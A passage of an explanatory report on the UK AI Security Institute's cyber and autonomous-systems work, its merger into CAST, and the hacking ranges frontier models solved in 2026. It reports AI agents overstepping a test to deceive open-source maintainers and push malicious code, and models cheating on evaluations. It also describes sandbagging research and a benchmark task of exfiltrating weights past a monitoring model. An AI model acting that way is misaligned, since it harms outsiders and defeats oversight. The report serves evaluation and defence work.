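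Part of the defensive work was meant to make models less useful to attackers. The team was assembling cyber prompts that were harmful or harmless "on balance", so that developers could decide which ones a model should refuse. This is hard to judge in hacking because an attacker and a defender may ask the same question. AISI was also studying how to give defenders better access to capable models than attackers had, which systems were most exposed, and whether AI would favour attack or defence overall.

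The renaming appears to have caused little of this. AISI's January 2025 advert had already described the same kinds of work, and the team was already called "Cyber Misuse". The agenda gives the NCSC and LASR a more explicit role, but AISI had been working with the government's national security experts on cyber tests since at least the previous spring.

### Autonomous systems and the replication benchmark

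The Autonomous Systems team investigated whether controls on AI models were good enough for the models' abilities, and whether a model could get around those controls or had any tendency to try. Its researchers were particularly worried about "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test, hiding a dangerous ability from its evaluators. To map what could go wrong, they borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

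The team's most developed test was for autonomous replication. The researchers divided self-replication into smaller abilities, divided those again, and wrote 50 tasks to cover them. In one task, a model had to do a legitimate job while copying a model's weights out of the system without a second language model noticing. AISI believed that no other benchmark covered the risk as fully. Testing the abilities separately helps show which ones models still lack, but a model that passed every task might still fail at the whole sequence, as agents had failed at long tasks in 2024.

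The researchers next planned to test whether an AI system could attack its own developer's computers well enough to steal model weights. They expected to build the test "in collaboration with the Cyber team", possibly using ranges with different levels of security around the weights, which a human thief would also have to get past. By then, the two teams also used the same agents. In 2024, the group that built AI agents for AISI's researchers was part of the Autonomous Systems team, but the 2025 agenda places this work under a separate heading, Capabilities Post-Training, whose researchers built agents for both cyber misuse and autonomous systems.

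## The joining of the two teams as CAST and its remit in 2026

AISI probably joined its cyber and autonomous systems teams between August 2025 and February 2026. The dates are inferred, because AISI does not seem to have announced the merger. Its list of blog posts, which runs to October 2026, covers grants, partnerships and new tools but no merger. AISI's director, Adam Beaumont, did not mention one either when he listed ten achievements of the year in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025).

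The earlier date comes from labels on AISI's website. In an older copy of the site, an August 2025 post about software for testing AI agents safely appears under "Autonomous Systems". A later copy of the same category page has the new heading "Cyber and Autonomous Systems" and lists work by both teams, including RepliBench, the 2025 replication benchmark, and a test of seven models on two cyber ranges. The newest post on that page dates from about the end of March 2026. The August 2025 post is missing because AISI has since moved it to "Engineering".

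The team labels on AISI's website are weak evidence for when the two teams merged. AISI clearly changed some labels afterwards, since an August 2024 post about automating AI research now carries the joint name, even though the teams were separate then. The teams could also have merged some time before anyone updated the website.

The later date is firmer, because by 26 February 2026 AISI was advertising for a *Head of Cyber and Autonomous Systems* to lead the "CAST portfolio". The joint structure therefore existed by then, at least formally. AISI did not explain the merger in the advert. The most likely reason is that the two teams had come to use the same agents and the same kinds of test, and that both needed to know how well models could hack.

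### Several teams under one head

In the February advert, AISI described CAST as several teams under a new head, working on cyber offence, cyber defence, the ability of AI agents to act alone, and systems that use complex tools. The teams sat within "Research Unit 2", one of AISI's research divisions. The merger may therefore have kept the old specialisms and given them a common leader and plan. AISI asked candidates for experience in only one of AI-enabled hacking, autonomous systems or advanced evaluation, as long as they had the breadth to lead the rest.

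The head decides which abilities matter and how to measure them, and oversees tests that range from single tasks to complete attacks. AISI also wanted the results to fit its risk models, so that they would not remain "isolated technical artefacts". A risk model sets out the steps that could lead to some harm. A score on a hacking test is useful to a minister mainly when it shows that AI can now do a step that used to need an expert. The head was to combine test results with red-teaming, outside research and data on real incidents, and judge whether the findings should change an estimate of risk or a policy position.

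The decisions themselves stay with others in government, as AISI was still only a directorate of DSIT in October 2026.

To address the recruitment problem that Hogarth complained about in 2023, the government added a £46,960 "technical talent allowance" to the post's ordinary civil service salary, bringing the total to £105,000 a year.

### Two accounts of the purpose

AISI described CAST's purpose differently in two other adverts from 2026. In *Cybersecurity Engineer*, for a post starting in the second quarter, it wrote that CAST maps the "capabilities and propensities" of AI (what models can do and what they tend to do) to inform security decisions that "reduce loss-of-control risks".

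AISI introduced the job by putting loss of control first, which is surprising because the engineer would spend about 60% of the time designing cyber ranges and hacking puzzles, the work of the Cyber Misuse Team a year earlier. It still mentioned misuse further down, and repeated its older argument that hacking skill is a bottleneck for other dangers. More than a year before, critics had feared that the word "security" would push loss of control out.

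In the other advert, the expression of interest that was online in November 2026, the AI Security Institute wrote that CAST measures what models, including open-weight ones, can do in cyber security, autonomy and AI research and development. AISI said it does this work because such models could cause serious harm if people misuse them or deploy them "without adequate oversight", wording that covers both of the old teams' concerns. The advert does not mention loss of control by name.

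This does not show a change of policy, because AISI wrote both texts to attract applicants and the expression of interest still includes a task about propensities, which is to check new kinds of behaviour such as cheating in tests. The wider list of subjects is more informative, because CAST's three subjects include AI research, which AISI had left out of the autonomous systems team's aims in its 2025 agenda.

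The work also seems to have become more specialised. In January 2025 the Cyber Misuse Team treated cyber security experience as a bonus for a research engineer. The 2026 engineering job required proven experience in at least one field such as penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission) or designing cyber ranges. The two jobs differ, so the comparison is rough.

### CAST among the other teams

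CAST does not do all of AISI's work on hacking or on misbehaving AI. The labels on the AI Security Institute's blog give a rough guide to who does what:

- The red team attacks models' safeguards and monitoring systems, and tests whether models act against their users' intentions.
- The criminal misuse team, which has no label of its own on the blog, studies how AI helps with crimes such as fraud.
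- The human influence team studies how AI persuades, flatters or misleads the people who talk to it.
- Researchers on model transparency study whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

Broadly, CAST studies what models can do and the red team studies what they will do, but their work overlaps. In a July 2026 post, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It listed the post under the red team, although it also advertised checking for such behaviour as part of CAST's daily work. CAST's remit also overlaps with AISI's work on criminal misuse, because the framework for testing such misuse, published in early 2026, covers both fraud and cybercrime.

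### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the 32-step range that AISI had built to imitate a small company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also solved a second range, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

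The Last Ones had obvious weaknesses as a guide to real attacks because its designers had planted a route to the goal, nobody defended the network, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), which AISI published on 1 December and filed under "Cyber & Autonomous Systems", reports the results for the hardest range so far.

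Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design, as Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told it to gain control of the research department's computers and gave it no further guidance.

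| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | About 20 machines in four sections | Separate Windows networks for the office, system management and research |
| Defences | No defenders or defensive tools | Protected internal traffic, automated protection on the machines, a dedicated workstation for administrators |
| Route to the goal | Planted by the designers | None planted |
| Results | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10; a later version: 6 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

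All three models tested on Zero Energy came from OpenAI. A fault in the computing infrastructure stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was also the faster and cheaper of the two successful models. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The models also worked in ways that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

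A misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines meant to block access, so the network was easier to attack than AISI had intended. This error cannot fully explain the result, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but it makes the range a less exact measure of what the models would do against a properly configured network.

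Other features of the test limit how far the result applies elsewhere. AISI had disabled safeguards that the public versions of the models have, and one of Windows' protections for login details was off because it did not work well in the simulation. Software on the machines could block some attacks, but no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion. The network was small and had no cloud services, on which most organisations now rely. However, Zorz noted AISI's view that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

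AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It had included this question, known as uplift, in its first cyber job advert nearly three years earlier. Uplift matters less for a model that can carry out a whole attack alone, but a model that works alone in a cyber range may still need a person's help against a defended network.

"Security" here means the security of computer systems, and the test quickly led to advice. On the same day, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026), Peter Haigh wrote that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install security updates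 quickly. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the NCSC wanted organisations to reassess their resilience now. The NCSC's response shows that government experts took the test seriously, but it does not independently confirm the result, because the NCSC had helped to review the range.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI tested the model with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the American institute that had worked with AISI to test OpenAI's o1. They published their preliminary findings on 23 July.

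The two institutes used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench consists of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. CAISI (2026) compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June, and with the leading American models:

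| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: overall score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench: flaws turned into the most severe kind of attack | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones: average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier, and the figures support this conclusion. But the average on The Last Ones does not show that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. One success is enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Three months earlier, no model was known to have completed the range.

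Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, whereas the testers had to disable those of the American models. Safeguards are in any case weaker protection for an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can try to train away its refusals, and the developer cannot withdraw the model. Open-weight models therefore matter to CAST even when they are behind the frontier. The AI Security Institute planned to test Kimi K3 again once its weights were public, on the same basis as other open models. It had found that recent open-weight models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

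The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than the Zero Energy results. The way the model was hosted limited the tests AISI and CAISI could run, so they based the estimate on ExploitBench alone. CAISI therefore gave it a wider margin of error than it gave the other models' estimates.

CAISI did not name CAST in its account, but testing open-weight models for hacking skill falls within CAST's remit. The two allied governments had a fairly traditional national security concern. They wanted to know how close a Chinese model was to the best American ones, and what a hostile state or criminal group would soon be able to run on its own computers.

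AISI could test Kimi K3 because the model had already been released. For unreleased American models, it depended on the goodwill of the developers and, in 2026, of the US government. In October the Trump administration dropped a request that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from AISI before release, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

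### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July, five days after the Kimi K3 findings came out, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. Some of the AI agents in the test had been acting on the real internet and against real people. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It published its findings in August in *Incident Report* (AISI, 2026).

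The evaluation compared a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI had run the evaluation 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, investigators found 19 cases of agents acting outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, which occurred in the same run. Mythos 5 acted outside those limits in about one in five of its 43 runs, although most of the cases were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

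In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and deceived its maintainers. One maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being alert.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agents had not broken out of a sealed environment. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think models trained to behave well needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve within the rules. The prompt is only a partial explanation, since agents also overstepped in runs with the right instructions.

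AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or whether they thought it was all part of the exercise. The answer matters for judging the models' intentions, but much less for the people affected.

The incident shows how artificial the old division between the two teams had become. AISI had set up a misuse test to learn what a model could do for a criminal, but the result was a small loss of control with no criminal involved. AISI drew a similar lesson, writing that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authority inside a research organisation, as well as from people who misuse public models. AISI did not say which team had run the evaluation, though cyber ranges are CAST's work.

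The red team investigated how common such behaviour was. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this general kind more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI also planned an outside review by METR, the Taskforce's former partner on autonomy.

To make its own testing more secure, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it would resume them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring that could flag or block an agent's actions, and a review of how it designed its tests. It admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

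On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reported that AISI had made all three changes, with help from the NCSC, and could resume "most evaluation activity". AISI described this as the first phase of the work. It had also promised extra checks that its tests were set up correctly, but the router error in Zero Energy, which it disclosed two months later, was another setup fault. This error gave the models an easier path inside the simulated network but no way out of it.
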